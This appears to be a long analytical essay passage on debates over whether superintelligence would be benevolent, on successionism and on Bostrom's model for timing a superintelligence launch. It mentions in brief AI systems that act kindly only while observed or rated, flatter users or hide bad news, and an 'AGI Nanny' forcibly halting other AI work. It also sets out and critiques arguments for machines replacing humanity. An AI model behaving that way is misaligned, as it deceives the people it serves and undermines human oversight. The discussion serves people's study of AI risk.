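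This is a good reply to the argument about random minds, but pessimists have a better argument. Developers choose a system based on how it behaves in training, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that cares about people and a system that cares only about high ratings will both be helpful while people are rating them. They may behave very differently once the second can get high ratings without people.

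### Whether intelligence brings kindness

Some people think that greater intelligence leads to greater cooperation, which would make a friendly superintelligence almost inevitable. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, defended this view in a 2008 paper that Goertzel and Pitt summarise. He drew on evolution and human history to argue that cooperation is more beneficial than the alternatives.

A simple example shows why he might be right. Suppose two traders each earn 3 a day by dealing honestly. If one of them cheats, he earns 5 that day, but the other stops trusting him and he earns only 1 a day afterwards. After two days he has 6, the same as if he had been honest. After three days he has 7 instead of 9, and he falls further behind every day. Cheating might therefore tempt a short-sighted trader but not a far-sighted one. A superintelligence would be extremely far-sighted, so by this argument it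 should be an excellent partner.

But the example works only because the victim can stop trading. If the cheat could seize the other trader's shop and keep all 6 a day, he would gain more by cheating from the first day onwards. People seldom have that option, because nobody is strong enough to rob everyone else and get away with it. Goertzel and Pitt warn that a person who could outwit the rest of humanity might abandon ethics, because no social contract would bind him. A superintelligence would have a selfish reason to cooperate with us only while we could do something for it that machines couldn't do more cheaply.

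Goertzel also argues from cooperation, but his argument is about how superintelligences would treat one another. He thinks agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that hide them, so he expects a network of AIs to form a "mindplex", something between a single mind and a society. That is plausible, but cooperation among AIs need not benefit humans, just as cooperation among the members of a cartel doesn't benefit their customers. Goertzel accepted in the debate that a mindplex could be malevolent.

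He also thinks compassion tends to grow with intelligence. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more affectionate than reptiles, and humans care about more kinds of creature than other mammals do. But mammals' affection may have more to do with raising their young than with intelligence. Octopuses are intelligent, but they live mostly alone and sometimes eat one another, and humans, the most intelligent animals, kill more than a billion pigs a year.

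Hugo de Garis, the cosmist AI researcher, concludes from the way people treat less intelligent creatures that a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about benefiting humans. In TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, Goertzel says that an AI might be as indifferent to us as he would be to ants if he were mowing down anthills to build a house. He doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because people are building AI systems to help and like humans.

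Goertzel's deeper argument is that real minds don't maximise a fixed reward. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about a very capable system with a foolish goal, such as turning everything into paperclips. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas instead describe intelligence as open-ended. In their account, a mind organises itself and develops with its surroundings, trying both to preserve itself as an individual and to grow beyond what it has been. A mind like that would probably not stay devoted to paperclips as it grew vastly more intelligent. Goertzel concludes that the paperclip danger comes from reward maximisation, not from AI in general.

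People can outgrow what evolution shaped them to do. Evolution favoured ancestors who spread their genes, but many of us use contraception and devote our lives to music or mathematics. This is also a reason for worry, because a machine could similarly outgrow the kindness its makers gave it.

An open-ended mind might also want resources that people need. Shapira argued that everyone shares one "game board", so one agent's success can prevent another's. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every playground game, but that winning isn't what his life is about. But the children are safe with him because he cares about them, and he and Shapira disagree about whether a superintelligence would care about us.

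Goertzel has looked for a convincing mathematical argument that a nasty AGI would probably become compassionate, but he admits he hasn't found one. He doesn't claim that every superintelligence would become kind, so his case depends on making AGI kind from the beginning.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt don't think anyone can guarantee a friendly AGI. They propose nine ways to make friendliness "significantly more likely than not", with examples from OpenCog, the open-source AGI project they were working on.

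They first propose designing an AGI's mind to have the full range of human ethical abilities, which they match to six kinds of memory. It should be able to compare a situation with earlier ones, feel another person's distress, reason from principles and act well out of habit. It should also notice when a moral question has come up, and consider whether its ends justify its means.

Next, people have to teach the system in an order that suits its development. They should teach it to share before they teach it about the nature of justice, and they should follow their own principles. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters inside a game, and to make the characters seek their teachers' approval at first. But kind behaviour in training may not continue outside it. A system that seeks approval has a good reason to be kind while its teacher can give or withhold that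 approval, but perhaps not afterwards.

Goertzel compares making an AGI benevolent to raising children. He told Shapira that it's "not that hard" to bring up a warm and loving child, and that he seems to have succeeded with his three adult children. When Shapira asked how much of their compassion was built in, Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it was, and said that an AGI's designers would have to build in something similar. Parents, by contrast, don't have to build in that capacity, and a badly raised child doesn't usually grow up able to overpower everyone else.

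To keep an AGI kind, Goertzel and Pitt would give it a few explicit top goals and let it work out its other goals from them. They would embed each top goal in a network of related ideas so that it would be hard to remove. They admit that a system may not pursue the goals written into it. OpenCog's characters at the time had goals such as getting energy and reducing uncertainty, and nobody had chosen these goals to make the characters friendly.

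An AGI that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes Goertzel's proposed solution, a design called GOLEM that can wrap around different AGI systems. He hopes it would be "steadfast", meaning it would keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. His later paper *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) explores how a system could keep its goals stable, or at least change them slowly.

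Part of the mathematics comes from fixed-point theorems. Suppose that each time a system modifies itself, the change at least halves the distance between any two sets of goals it might have had. Ten modifications then shrink that distance at least a thousandfold. If the modifications also keep the system within a certain range of goals, it will approach one particular set of goals in that range, which further modifications will leave unchanged. If every set of goals in that range is kind, the system will stay kind.

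The difficulty is showing that a real system meets these conditions. Goertzel believes he has shown how to keep goals stable in a system well above human level, which could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He hasn't shown how to do this for an AGI about as intelligent as a person. His mathematics is therefore least useful during the period he considers most dangerous, between human-level AGI and superintelligence.

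Goertzel and Pitt therefore want the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with a lot of human involvement. Goertzel's team has already seen problems with its experimental agent, OmegaCLAW, which combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. The agent sometimes disabled itself or completely misunderstood what a user wanted. It now tests changes on a clone of itself first. This is a sensible way to catch a broken program, but it could easily miss a change in goals that would cause trouble only once the system was more powerful.

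Three of the proposals concern the people an AGI interacts with. Goertzel and Pitt would connect it closely to the "global brain", meaning people, computers and the internet working together, so that it could learn ethics from many people at once. But learning from people online can go badly. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because Twitter users had got it to post racist abuse. Goertzel and Pitt recognise that much online discussion is shallow and takes place between people who already agree. They want new tools for long conversations between opponents, modelled on a method that helped South Africans negotiate a peaceful end to apartheid. These conversations would produce the blended values for the AGI's top goals.

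Goertzel and Pitt also propose creating a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that went wrong. The idea comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and, like human cooperation, relies on rough equality of power. Goertzel and Pitt accept that it would fail if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the others. It would also fail if every member had the same fault, as copies of one program probably would.

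The last two proposals are about timing. Goertzel and Pitt want researchers to advance ethical theory together with AGI software, and to develop AGI sooner rather than later. Because computers keep getting faster, they expected the same ideas to produce slower, more manageable progress in 2012 than they would ten years later. If development was delayed, they warned, people with little interest in ethics might eventually rush ahead by brute force. Whatever its merits in 2012, this argument is much weaker now, because it relied on computers being slower and AI companies already have enormous amounts of computing power.

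They also considered buying time with an "AGI Nanny", a system with at least human-level intelligence that would monitor the world and forcibly prevent anyone from building more advanced AGI until people knew how to do it safely. They saw no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but didn't know how such a system could come to power ethically.

Goertzel still wants to move quickly. In *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto* (November 2023), he says he is working to bring about beneficial AGI "sooner rather than later" and that his readers probably should be too. He told Shapira that he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, because he expects his own group to reach AGI first. That reason doesn't apply to people who doubt that his group is ahead. Wood (2024), a sympathiser, warns in *For Beneficial General Intelligence, good intentions aren’t enough!* that the most urgent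 dangers come from the systems that will exist before beneficial AGI does.

### Open and decentralised development

Goertzel thinks an AGI's values will depend on who controls it as well as how it works. He expects a single owner to shape the AGI's mind to serve the owner's narrow interests. His platform SingularityNET therefore runs AI programs on many computers with no central owner. *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, proposes that people around the world help write the rules for AGI.

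Goertzel argues that thousands or millions of people governing an AGI would be much less likely to give it a narrow, destructive goal. He also thinks openness makes AGI safer, as it often does software, because more people can find the mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt argue that secrecy offers poor protection because outsiders can seize a secret project and members can defect.

The comparison with ordinary software is only partly right. A programmer can read Linux's code and spot an error, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers, and researchers understand only a little of what those numbers do. Openness would help more with Goertzel's own designs, which store some of their knowledge as explicit logical statements.

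Open release also gives an AGI to people who want to do harm. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that terrorists could copy an open project and make something terribly destructive. They point out, however, that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge that is already public, because few of them have the skill to turn it into working technology. AGI would remove much of this protection, since it could supply that skill. Its developers also could not recall it once people had copied it, whereas a company can switch off its own servers.

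Goertzel answers that concentrated power is worse. Asked about the period after human-level AGI arrives, he said there were two realistic options: either varied groups in every country have AGI, or Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each control one. This is a serious argument against letting a few rulers control AGI, but spreading control doesn't make the AGI benevolent. It would also give the largest number of people control over AGI during the period Goertzel fears most, when people will be trying to use it for their own ends.

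He also cares what work an AGI does early on, because he expects it to learn values from that work. He would rather it taught children, cared for patients and helped scientists than maximised a company's profits or an army's victories. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* similarly suggests that the ethics of today's narrow AI may affect the ethics of the first powerful AGIs.

An AI can learn bad behavior even from doing good work. A tutoring system that depends on its pupils' ratings may learn to flatter them, and an AI nursing assistant may learn that patients complain less when it hides bad news. Developers fix the internal settings of most current language models before release, so these models don't learn directly from their work, and a hospital could use one for years without making it kinder.

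### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

Some researchers want stronger assurance than good design and teaching can offer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. Its method requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier to check that the AI meets that definition. Goertzel responded with a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*.

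Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that it was probably out of reach to prove that an AGI would be friendly. Mathematicians would have to make dramatic advances in several fields. Someone would have to define friendliness formally, and philosophers have struggled for centuries to do that for morality. The proof would probably also need a formal model of the physical world, but physics still has no complete and consistent theory.

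In 2026 Goertzel thought the main obstacle was making a formal model of the human world. AI can already help write mathematical proofs, but he said a friend trying to produce an open formal version of all known mathematics couldn't afford the server time. Describing human society precisely enough to prove theorems about it would be far harder.

These objections make a strong case against any proof that an AGI will always be friendly, but they don't rule out more limited proofs, such as a proof that a program can't send data outside a particular network. Omohundro has suggested replacing the world's software with formally verifiable programs. Goertzel thinks this would be a very good idea but doubts it would guarantee that no rogue AGI could appear.

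The lack of a proof that a superintelligence would be benevolent doesn't make it reasonable to build one anyway. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall, but they have to show that it's very unlikely to. Goertzel and Pitt say that nobody can estimate how much their nine measures would improve the odds. So even someone who accepts every measure can't tell whether the remaining risk would be one in a million or one in three.

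### The evidence from language models

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. That October, Goertzel replied in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* with many of the arguments above. He added that language models already show that intelligence and values aren't independent, and that people can influence a model's values through training. He also objected that the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible, a view he thinks will leave the field to people who don't care about safety. But as a reader pointed out in the comments, the book's claim is only about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

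Training gives some support to Goertzel's hope that people can teach values to machines, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Developers can train the same model to be polite or abusive without changing its intelligence much, as the thesis would lead us to expect.

Language models have also made it easier to teach a computer about human values. When Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, it was hard to imagine how a programmer could do this. Models now learn a great deal about those values from text, and most could explain what is wrong with selling the harmful sleeping pill. It's much less clear that they would act on this knowledge when they could gain by ignoring it, and some models behaved badly enough in 2026 to make that a practical concern.

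Language models are poor evidence for or against most of Goertzel's programme, because they weren't built by his methods. They lack his explicit hierarchy of goals and, he thinks, the structure that human-level AGI needs. His team is building a different system, Hyperon, which he hopes will understand itself and reflect on what it does. At the time of his debate with Shapira, the team hadn't yet given OmegaCLAW its planned compassionate goals, so it had no results on whether those goals would last.

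The failures of language models therefore don't show that Goertzel's approach would fail. But he told Shapira that the mainstream industry isn't taking the steps he considers necessary for a compassionate AGI. If one of the leading companies turns a language model into the first superintelligence, even Goertzel's arguments give us little reason to expect it to be kind.

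## Whether machine successors would be a good outcome

Goertzel wants a superintelligence that treats people well, whereas successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machine minds to replace humanity. In an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, David A. Price called people in the AI industry who think this way "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline of Landymore's report on the essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, overstates the case, since Landymore claims only that some of them are "pretty okay with" that outcome.

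### Merging, moral standing and replacement

Successionism differs from the view that humans should merge with machines, though people often confuse the two. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman thought merging was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence. The most extreme version he has described is uploading human brains to the cloud, which he said he would love.

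Elon Musk used the same metaphor in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many people took him to mean that AI should replace humanity. That is a natural reading, though Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

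If a woman uploads her mind and the upload is her, she has survived in a new form, but a machine built from scratch could know everything about her without being her. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that this difference matters less than it seems, because ordinary humans would die out either way. Torres expects that posthumans who ran the world would have no use for the rest of us and would want the resources we use. Our extinction is likely if they don't care about us. But people look after elderly parents and protect wild animals that are of no use to them, so Torres also has to show that posthumans would be indifferent.

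Successionism also differs from the view that machines should have moral standing, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. Someone can think it wrong to torture a conscious machine without wanting machines to take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), holds both views. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans shouldn't resist the rise of AI.

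Some people expect machines to take over but don't welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a leading AI laboratory who thinks an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, will permanently rule humanity. He told her this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was much better than everyone dying.

### From *Mind Children* to the worthy successor

The best-known early statement of successionism is *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. He argued that people had always passed on culture along with their genes, but that machines would soon be able to carry culture forward without us, and much faster. He considered these machines our children because they would inherit our knowledge. They would work for us at first, then go their own way, and humanity, like an aged parent, would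 "silently fade away". Moravec thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

He also described how people might join the machines. A robot surgeon would scan a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and write a program to imitate it. Once the patient confirmed that the program felt the same as the original, the surgeon would remove that layer and start on the next. By the end, the mind would be running on a computer. Moravec believed the patient would survive, because he thought a person is a pattern and not a particular body, but if he was wrong, the procedure would kill the patient and leave only an imitation.

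The comparison with aged parents is misleading because parents die of old age whatever their children do, while humanity has no fixed lifespan and might last for millions of years. Being remembered would also do little to make up for dying out.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted that people would fight over whether to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, trillions of times more capable than humans. The Cosmists would want to build these godlike machines as the next step in the evolution of the universe. The Terrans would want to stop the Cosmists because artilects might exterminate humanity. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but dreaded what would follow.

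He thought the Terrans would have to attack before the artilects existed, because they would be far too weak afterwards. The Cosmists would know this and prepare for war. He concluded that billions of people would die, based on the rising death tolls of past wars and the weapons he expected by late in the century.

De Garis's point about attacking early is serious, and Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres that violate an international halt follows similar reasoning. His own estimate of deaths is much weaker, because the far more powerful weapons built since 1945 haven't produced a war deadlier than the Second World War. De Garis also gives too little weight to compromise. For example, the two sides could agree to delay artilects until there was a way to protect the people who didn't want them.

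Sutton thinks power will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

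The last of these reasons is the weakest. Intelligence gave humans power over other animals, but the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it could happen in 2035 or in 3035, and it could still be bad. He accepts that some possible outcomes are bad but encourages people to think positively about succession. In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

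His main reason for pride is that AI would begin a new stage of the universe, following the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people could understand the minds they design and so improve them deliberately. This argument fits today's neural networks poorly, because even their makers barely understand them.

Sutton also said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't make it safe to hand over power, since the Nazis were human too. When Sutton said he was open to change because humanity's record is far from perfect, Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what the Bolsheviks planned. Patel suggested teaching AIs to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, as parents teach their children. Sutton agreed that people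 should try to make the future good and added that change should be voluntary, though succession isn't inevitable if people are free to refuse it.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, is more selective about which machines should take over. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor must be conscious and that it must keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience, which he calls autopoiesis. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he imagines simulating "a trillion years of vastly expansive post-human bliss". Shapiro (2026) reports Faggella's view that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*.

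Being conscious and continuing to develop aren't enough to make a machine a worthy successor. It would also have to treat others well, since a machine could meet both criteria while torturing other minds in ever more inventive ways. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who appeared on *The Trajectory*, offers a gentler version of the idea. The successor he describes is a wiser civilisation, in which AI helps people think more clearly about what is good.

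### The argument in premises

The basic argument for replacing humanity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What makes a life valuable is the mind living it, not the species it belongs to.
2. Machine minds could have more of what is valuable than human minds do.
3. So replacing humans with machines could be a gain.

The first premise is attractive because it would be wrong to hurt a friendly alien, even though it has no human DNA. Musk says the Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital life.

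The second premise is harder to judge. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, explains that most philosophers think nothing has higher moral standing than a human being, and asks whether future beings might nevertheless deserve priority over us. A successionist doesn't need to claim that machines would have higher standing, since they could live longer and more happily than we do, and there could be far more of them. Shapiro, who used to be a successionist, still thinks humans have no special physical property that would keep them superior to machines. This is a good reason to expect very capable machines, but it doesn't show that they would feel anything.

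Even if both premises are true, they show only that a world with these machines could be better. To justify replacing people, a successionist must also claim that the gain would make up for what those people lose. Three imaginary successors help test the whole argument.

If the value of a mind depends on its experiences, machines that felt nothing would have no such value, even if they spread across a thousand galaxies and proved every theorem anyone could want. The second premise would be false of them, and replacing people with them would be a pure loss. Someone could avoid this conclusion by valuing intelligence or complexity for its own sake, but that has strange results. In the comments on *Alignment and succession*, a critique of successionism, even a reader who defends a moderate form of the view says we should be extremely sceptical of any formula that gives the most value to a uniform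 cloud of gas. Sutton's argument about the stages of the universe has a similar problem, because machines would begin his age of design whether or not they felt anything.

Even if machine successors were conscious and extremely happy, it is doubtful that their happiness would make up for killing everyone to get the Earth. If a landlord murders a sad family and moves a happier one into their flat, the second family's happiness doesn't excuse the murders. A successionist who judges actions only by the total good they produce could reply that the machines' gain is large enough to outweigh even eight billion murders. But most people would reject the same reasoning from the landlord, even if he had housed many happy families.

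Finally, suppose that over three centuries everyone freely decides not to have children. The last people die of old age, having handed the world to happy machines they admire. Nobody has killed or deceived anyone, so there is much less for the machines' happiness to make up for. This is the best case for succession, but it requires everyone to agree. If a thousand families refused, respecting their choice would mean leaving them somewhere to live and raise children, so humanity would survive alongside the machines.

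### Objections and replies

Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. A language model trained on human writing can describe a headache whether or not it feels anything, so asking it doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A successionist can reply that the chance is worth taking. If there is a 10% chance that the machines are conscious, and a civilisation of conscious machines would contain a thousand times as much value as ours, then the expected value of the machine civilisation is a hundred times the value of ours.

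But the machines could have that chance without people disappearing. The Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars, so humanity could keep the Sun and its planets and leave almost everything else to machines. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a deal of this kind, in which current human values govern the surrounding region of space and AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. Replacing humanity as well would add very little value, so even if the figure of a thousand is right, it is a much stronger reason to create machine minds than to replace humanity.

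Many people also object to machine successors because they care about their own children and their own kind. Nina Panickssery makes this case in *Why I am not a successionist*. She contrasts humans' evolution from chimp-like ancestors with an imagined scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She would rather our actual descendants spread through space, even if that happened more slowly and produced less total good.

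Sutton would reply that we can choose to count AIs as our descendants too. Adoption shows that a parent doesn't need a genetic link to a child. But adoptive parents make that choice for themselves and then spend years caring for the child, and an AI company can't make the choice for eight billion people.

Partiality has limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own child instead of a more talented stranger, but she may not hurt the stranger's child to help her own. In the same way, preferring a human future wouldn't entitle us to mistreat conscious machines, but it does give us a reason not to hand the future over to them simply because they would enjoy it more.

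Successionists can answer the objection about killing by ruling out killing, as Sutton does when he asks for voluntary change. Some might add that everyone alive today will die anyway and that new people will take their place. But that doesn't make killing harmless, because someone killed at thirty who would have died at eighty loses fifty years of life.

Another criticism concerns why people believe in successionism. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, argues that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Like the history behind the TESCREAL critique, this explanation is a reason to check successionist arguments carefully, but not to reject them.

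### What counts as a catastrophe

Two people can agree on how likely each outcome of building a superintelligence is and still disagree about the risk. Suppose that launching one has a 70% chance of leaving people alive and flourishing, a 20% chance that happy machines kill everyone, and a 10% chance that machines without feelings do. Someone who considers everyone's death a catastrophe in either case would put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. A successionist who thinks the happy machines make up for the deaths would put it at 10%. If both would accept a risk of up to 15%, only the successionist would launch.

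A successionist who insists on free consent would also refuse. The people the happy machines killed didn't agree to die, so the figure goes back up to 30%. On a person-affecting view, the figure is also the full 30%, because the machines' happiness can't make up for the deaths.

Successionists may also object to outcomes that other people would welcome. Torres quotes the news site Vox, which defines successionists as people who think it wrong even to align AIs with human values. Many people would be relieved if humans stayed in charge of obedient AI for ever and never allowed better minds to exist, but a successionist of this kind would consider it a terrible waste.

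Successionism can also be a reason to delay AGI. Faggella's episode with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, belongs to a series about which posthuman futures are preferable. If machines with no feelings took over, they might prevent any worthy successor from existing. Someone who wants a conscious successor therefore has a strong reason to wait until researchers can tell whether a machine is conscious.

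## The lives lost by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, up to 170,000 more people would die for each day its launch was delayed, whatever the reason.

Delaying superintelligence would harm the people who die shortly before its cures arrive. If the cures come in 2041 instead of 2040, the people who die in 2040 lose their chance of being saved. The delay wouldn't affect people dying today, because nobody can launch a superintelligence yet. Even if the superintelligence needs ten years to develop and test its treatments, starting a year later still means finishing a year later.

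At the present rate, a year's delay results in about 62 million deaths. A catastrophe would kill everyone, a little over eight billion people, so each percentage point of catastrophe probability adds about 82 million expected deaths. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A year of safety research might easily lower a 50% risk by that much, but a risk of half a percent is too small to fall that far.

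### What faster medicine could achieve

Dario Amodei describes the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI systems that together work like "a country of geniuses in a data center". The essay's central idea, according to the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead!*, is that these systems could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade.

Amodei thinks a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, make much of the other progress in biology possible. Small groups of talented people make most of these discoveries, so he expects millions of expert AIs to make far more. He predicts treatments for nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years.

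Testing the treatments would be slower than inventing them. Amodei replies that trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. If a drug cured nine out of ten people with a fatal cancer, a small trial would show it within months. This argument is weaker for ageing. Researchers would have to wait decades to find out whether a drug gives 60-year-olds another fifty healthy years, unless they find early signs that reliably predict the result.

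AI's contribution so far has been much smaller. AlphaFold has given biologists predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. VTC News' *AI siêu trí tuệ có thể giúp con người sống tới 1.400* describes a personalised cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck, developed with algorithms that help analyse the mutations in each patient's tumour. The vaccine is still in trials. Both are uses of narrow AI, and neither comes close to a century of progress in a decade. But Amodei was writing about much more capable systems, so he may still be right.

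Someone can accept his hopes for medicine and still want to slow down, as Amodei himself now does.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Roman Yampolskiy and others have compared building AGI to playing Russian roulette with the human species. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her tomorrow, but without it she will probably die within months. If it succeeds, she gains many years in better health.

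To see how much risk is worth taking, Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

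If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, people would have a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, an average of 140 years, which is still more than 40. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison with surgery makes the gamble seem more reasonable than it is. Most patients who accept very dangerous operations have little time left. A healthy woman with 40 years ahead of her would probably refuse an operation with a 90% chance of killing her, even if the surgeon promised her centuries of life if she survived. She could also wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom's main model is about how long she should wait.

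### How long to wait

Suppose that safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe by a tenth each year. If the risk is 50% now, waiting a year lowers it to 45%. That adds 70 years to each person's life expectancy, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70. But in the model, everyone also has a one-in-forty chance of dying during that year, before the launch. This lowers life expectancy by only about 17 years, so waiting is well worth it.

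If the risk is only 5%, a year's work lowers it by half a percentage point, which adds 7 years to life expectancy. The chance of dying during that year subtracts more than 30 years, so it is better to launch at once.

The best waiting time in years is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens now. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), which is about 0.105 when *g* is 10%. A negative answer means it is best to launch immediately.

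With *g* at 10%, the formula gives a wait of about 9.4 years if the starting risk is 50%, about eight months if it is 20%, and no wait if it is 5%. These results match the waits that Bostrom publishes. In every case with a wait, the launch happens when the risk has fallen to the same level, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), or about 19%, so a higher starting risk only makes the wait longer.

The acceptable risk depends on how fast safety improves. Under the formula, if safety work halved the risk every year, it would be best to launch once the risk fell to about 3%. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the threshold would be 69%. With no progress at all, it would be best to launch at any risk below 97%, as in the choice between now and never. Häggström is appalled that the model sometimes favours an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. It does so because waiting gains nothing when safety isn't improving.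 Many people would instead see a lack of progress as a reason to look for another way to cure ageing.

The figure of 19% also depends on the death rate. If one person in forty died every year, there would be about 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the true number. That constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, when most people now alive will still be fairly young. A rate of 1% is more realistic for the next two decades, and with it the same formula gives a launch at a risk of about 8%. The wait from a starting risk of 50% becomes 17 years instead of 9.4, and the wait from 20% becomes more than eight years instead of eight months. This is only a rough correction, because the real rate rises as people age, but it agrees with the simple count of lives. At a risk of 8%, a year's delay lowers the risk by a tenth, or 0.8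 percentage points, and about the same share of people die during that year.

### What changes the answer

In the basic model, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as one next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, at which a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth as much as one now. Discounting removes most of the value of living for 1,400 years, so it favours waiting longer. It also lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between building AGI now and never building it, from 97% to about 44% by a calculation from the same death rates.

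If life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, people have a reason to launch sooner. But making life a thousand times better would hardly shorten the wait more than making it a few times better. Once the future is worth far more than the present, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it, and launching too early lowers that chance. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, so that it favors an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

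Most people are also averse to risk. Ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He includes a modest amount of risk aversion, taken from health economics, which makes the waits somewhat longer. On its own, it would lower the limit in the choice between now and never from 97% to only about 93%.

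The table gives Bostrom's waits if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row after the first adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
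| Modest risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These waits are for an average person, and people differ greatly. By the basic formula, someone with eight years left to live should accept a launch with a 54% risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model assumes superintelligence would bring, so she would lose almost nothing by waiting ten years. But there can be only one first launch, and it would put both at risk.

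Many ethicists give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The argument assumes that the poor would receive the treatments. Those who couldn't afford them would share the risk of extinction and get nothing in return. Bostrom leaves the question of who benefits to other work.

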